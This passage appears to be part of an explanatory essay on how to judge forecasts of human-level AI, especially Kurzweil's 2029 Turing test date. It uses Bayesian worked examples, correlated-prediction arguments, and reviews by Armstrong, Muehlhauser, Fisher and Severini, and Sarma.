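Armstrong and Sotala found little support for a popular explanation called the "Maes-Garreau law", the writer Kevin Kelly's proposal that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kurzweil, who will turn 81 in 2029 and hopes to live indefinitely, seems to fit the pattern well. But of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

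## What does a track record tell us about a forecast still open?

A track record can change how likely an open forecast seems, but often by much less than its length suggests. Kurzweil's 1999 book gave 2029 as the date when a machine would pass the Turing test. Volunteers graded the same book's predictions for 2009 and 2019, and fewer than half had come true on time. If that is because everything takes twice as long as he expects, a machine would pass the test in 2059 rather than 2029.

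### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a track record should shift someone's belief from one date to the other. A reader multiplies their starting odds by the probability of the record under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose a forecaster made ten unrelated predictions and four came true on time. If the forecaster's dates are about right, give each prediction a 70% chance of coming true on time. If everything takes twice as long, give each one 30%, since a few things will still arrive early. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them for Kurzweil. The chance of exactly four successes is then:

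dates about right: 210 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3⁶ = 3.7%

everything takes twice as long: 210 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7⁶ = 20.0%

(There are 210 ways to choose which four came true.) The record is about 5.4 times as probable if everything takes twice as long. Someone who began with even odds should end up giving 2059 an 84% chance and 2029 a 16% chance. Other inputs give quite different answers:

| Chance of success on time if dates are about right | Chance if everything takes twice as long | Starting odds | Final probability of 2059 |
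|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | Even | 84% |
| 60% | 50% | Even | 65% |
| 70% | 30% | 4 to 1 for 2029 | 58% |

Neither hypothesis favours 2054, the average of the two dates in the first row, so it would be a mistake to expect the machine then. The example leaves out other possibilities, such as a forecaster with no skill, or one whose predictions are late by very different amounts, as Kurzweil's seem to be.

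By late 2026, AI systems themselves also provide direct evidence. If today's chatbots are ten times as probable if the forecast comes true in 2029 as if it comes true in 2059, the odds in the first row shift back to almost two to one for 2029. The forecaster's past record matters less as direct evidence about the technology accumulates.

### A hundred predictions from one trend

With 100 unrelated predictions and the same 40% success rate, the ratio would be about 23 million to one instead of 5.4 to one. Kurzweil's record is weaker evidence than that because many of his predictions follow from the assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper at a rising rate. If that assumption is wrong, dozens of them can fail together.

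A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. Let *r* be the average correlation between predictions, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they all succeed or fail together. Then *n* predictions are worth about as much as this many unrelated ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If *r* is only 0.1, 100 predictions give about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and the ratio of 23 million to one falls to roughly five to one. If *r* is 0.3, they give about as much evidence as three.

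Easy predictions raise the score without adding any information. Suppose the forecaster in the example adds ten safe statements, each with a 95% chance of coming true under either hypothesis. The score will probably rise from 40% to nearly 70%. But because that chance is the same under both hypotheses, each statement's ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Failed predictions in other fields matter only if the forecaster reasoned in the same way there. Kurzweil claimed that one law covers computing, medicine and much else, so his failed prediction about lifespans counts against that law, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a machine can hold a two-hour conversation. New drugs need years of trials, and a convincing artificial sense of touch needs equipment for the whole body, but a chatbot needs neither. His predictions about language software are the closest to the Turing test, and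 they did better than most. Still, it is better to choose the relevant predictions before seeing the grades, because a reader who chooses afterwards can make almost any forecaster look reliable.

### A right date for the wrong reasons

If a machine wins Kurzweil's bet in 2029, the win will come earlier than his method predicts when it uses measured hardware trends. In 1999 he expected affordable hardware to match the brain in 2020, and he allowed nine more years for the software. At the rates of improvement Epoch AI has measured, hardware at that price will reach his estimate of the brain's computing capacity between 2031 and 2037. Adding the same nine years gives 2040 to 2046.

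A machine that passed the Turing test in 2029 would therefore arrive more than a decade earlier than Kurzweil's own method implies. Bigger budgets, and training on text instead of copying the brain, could make up for the slower fall in computing prices and make the 2029 date correct. That would lend little support to his 2045 forecast, which depends on prices falling much faster than they have.

One reply is that the route to the Singularity doesn't matter. Fisher and Severini point out that Vinge took this view in 1983. He was more certain that the Singularity would happen than of how it would happen, and he called the process "not important". This is reasonable when thousands of people are trying many approaches, but a forecaster who doesn't specify a route can't use one to work out the year.

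A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's remark that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chipmaker knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. Fisher and Severini find Kurzweil's way of thinking in the writings of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything". If such beliefs attracted some of the money that sped up AI, a correct date would partly reflect Kurzweil's influence.

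### The forecaster people remember

Many people have put dates on human-level AI, and the one whose date turns out right will get press attention. Armstrong and colleagues collected 95 forecasts and found that the dates, excluding those beyond 2100, had a standard deviation of 26 years. If those dates follow a bell curve, a five-year window near the middle contains about seven of them, and one 26 years from the middle still contains about four. So several people will seem to have foreseen human-level AI almost whenever it arrives.

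When many people make many forecasts, some will come true by luck. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert predictions about politics, calls these "lucky hits that are inevitable" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*). Track records based on memory are even less reliable because, as Armstrong and colleagues warn, people unconsciously misremember their own past predictions as having been right. It is therefore better to use only what a forecaster wrote at the time.

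This objection is weaker against Kurzweil than against most forecasters. He was famous for predicting human-level AI by 2029 long before that date began to look plausible, so people in 2026 didn't single him out just because his forecast had started to look right.

There are further reasons to give Kurzweil credit. He named a year that most AI researchers thought extreme, bet money on it and has kept to it for 27 years, while the median date in surveys of researchers has moved towards his. His main claim, that growing computing power would drive progress in AI, has held up well. He also briefly mentioned training large neural networks on written documents. Armstrong and colleagues thought his 42% score for 2009 impressive because many of the predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong, such as his prediction that people would combine unused computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers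 with the hardware capacity of a human brain.

One reason to think Kurzweil was lucky is that he never derived the nine years he allowed for software from anything. In 1990, he had given a fifty-year range for when a machine would pass the Turing test. If he had assumed in 1999 that computing power doubled every 18 months instead of every 12, his hardware date would have been 2032 and his Turing test date about 2041. With many people making forecasts, someone was likely to make the guesses that led to the right year.

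If a machine passes the Turing test by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for predicting that this would take a few decades and that computing power would matter most. But his method gave him little reason to choose 2029 over 2041, so getting the year right would be mostly luck.

### A framework for judging a forecast in advance

Armstrong and colleagues wanted a way to assess predictions before anyone knows the outcome. They first identify the type of prediction: a timeline, a scenario ("if this happens, that will follow"), a plan, or a general claim about the field. They then ask how the forecaster reached it. The possible methods include a model of causes, a trend extended without knowing its causes, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument and plain judgement. After that they restate the prediction so that it can fail, look for hidden assumptions and check it against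 whatever evidence exists. Their framework, applied to Kurzweil's 2029, gives something like this:

| Question | Kurzweil's 2029 |
|---|---|
| What type of prediction is it? | A timeline |
| How did he reach it? | An extended trend for hardware, and mostly his own judgement for software |
| What would count as failure? | No machine wins under the rules of his bet by the end of 2029 |
| What does it assume? | That researchers can turn brain scans into working software within about nine years |
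| What evidence is there? | His earlier predictions, and machines passing shorter and easier tests |
| Does it need new ideas or only steady work? | He expected mostly steady work, but the transformer was a new idea |

Their "counterfactual resiliency" check tests whether a model would still have worked if history had gone slightly differently. They apply it to Hanson's sequence of growth modes. The ancient Greeks might have started a slower industrial revolution, or Europe might have had little coal and industrialized much later, so the dates in the sequence look too accidental to support a forecast. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns fails the same check because a meteor could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years. They conclude that the law is best read as a literary device.

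Moore's law and similar trends in computing pass the check, because Armstrong and colleagues could hardly imagine a modern technological civilisation in which computers had not improved exponentially. But the check is only as good as the imagination of the people who use it. By 2014, when the paper came out, the price-performance of ordinary processors had already been improving much more slowly for about nine years. (The paper also gives the move "from transistors to GPUs" as an example of the trend surviving a change of technology, though GPUs are made of transistors.)

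Armstrong and colleagues recommend paying more attention to Kurzweil's model than to his personal judgement, because he grades his own predictions generously, which suggests that he learns little from feedback. With realistic prices, the model now gives a date in the 2040s, so following their advice weakens the case for 2029, the date Kurzweil himself still predicts.

Forecasters' expertise and methods do not reliably show whose forecast will prove correct. In 1955, four of the best-qualified people in computing, including John McCarthy, proposed that ten men could make a significant advance in machine intelligence in a single summer. They had built relevant machines and models, and had divided the problem sensibly. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy. The experts were more credible by any reasonable standard, but they were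 badly wrong, and Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade.

But Dreyfus also concluded that no work possible at the time would lead directly to intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers should consider non-digital machines. That part of his forecast looks worse now than it did in 2014, because language models run on digital computers. So even a settled reputation for accuracy can change when someone grades the same forecasts a decade later.

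### Can anyone grade long-range forecasts?

Luke Muehlhauser took up this question because his employer, Open Philanthropy, used long-range forecasts in choosing what to fund. He looked for studies that had graded large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found several, including those by Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti, and commissioned another. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

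Vague wording makes some forecasts hard to check. In 1964, someone predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which might describe a chess computer or a program that does well only on intelligence tests. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. In 1967, the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 was forecast to be about 232 million, but the two sources that Muehlhauser's graders found gave substantially different figures, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

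Forecasters also rarely say how confident they are. Someone whose predictions come true half the time judged the odds well if they gave each one a 50% chance, but was far too confident if they gave each one 90%. Kurzweil attached no probabilities to the predictions in his chapters on 2009 and 2019, so we can't tell whether his confidence was justified. His bet with Kapor shows only that he thought a computer was more likely than not to pass the Turing test by 2029.

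Most of these studies also have nothing to compare the scores with. Tetlock avoided this by giving his experts fixed choices, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same. Random guessing would get a third of those right. Nobody can write a similar list of alternatives to Kurzweil's prediction that people would wear computers in their jewellery. Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasters with ordinary educated people who answer the same questions at the same time, or with a simple extension of the existing trend.

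In a discussion of the review *How Feasible Is Long Range Forecasting*, a commenter objected that people keep treating this as a yes-or-no question, when long-range forecasting is obviously feasible for some events and not for others. That seems right, since a 1980 forecast of the world's population in 2000 was 6.35 billion, only about 4% too high, but hardly anyone can say who will win the election after next. The arrival of human-level AI is somewhere between these two in predictability, and past forecasting scores don't show how close it is to either.

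### Assumptions about history

Fisher and Severini doubt that better grading would settle the argument. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who think AI will transform society, and skeptics. They think the two camps disagree less about technology than about three questions that science can't settle: whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether progress tends to be exponential, steady or slowing.

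Fisher and Severini argue that these assumptions can be hard to spot. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the surveys, and Fisher and Severini suspect that many had already absorbed the older arguments. If so, the survey results partly reflected Vinge's and Kurzweil's views, while seeming more respectable.

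Skeptics of the singularity favour S-curves, but their own forecasts can also be wrong. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. It has since reached about 92% in the United States, though Modis had said that his figure was only notional.

Fisher and Severini go too far in treating all three questions as impossible to answer with evidence. People can measure whether progress is slowing. Fisher and Severini themselves cite a 2020 study in which economists found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years. The question of how far ahead anyone can predict was serious when Kurzweil named 2029 in 1999, but it matters much less with about three years to go.

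### What forecasters do differently now

According to Sarma and colleagues, the main change is that forecasters now test themselves on questions they can settle within months or a couple of years. Kurzweil had to wait ten years for comparable feedback on his book. From 2021 to 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had people predict scores on standard AI tests. Both AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, underestimated progress. By the second year the AI researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

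Definitions have improved as well. Careful forecasters now distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it changes the economy. The gaps can be long. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Some researchers also survey the same experts repeatedly, which shows whether a change in the results comes from individuals changing their minds or from different people responding.

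It is still unclear whether skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. In one tournament, superforecasters and specialists spent months discussing the risks from AI and still disagreed substantially at the end. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to use forecasts of AGI much as military planners use scenarios, preparing for several plausible futures without waiting for agreement on a date. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the predicted date would change if investment fell, because the answers are more useful to decision-makers.

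Surveys, prediction markets and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates, but they aren't very independent of one another. Survey respondents and market traders read about the same new systems, and many of them have read about the computing models. Sarma and colleagues describe the methods as independent and say that their agreement strengthens the signal, though they acknowledge elsewhere that forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Agreement that arises this way is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent methods, just as 100 predictions from one trend are much weaker evidence than 100 independent predictions.
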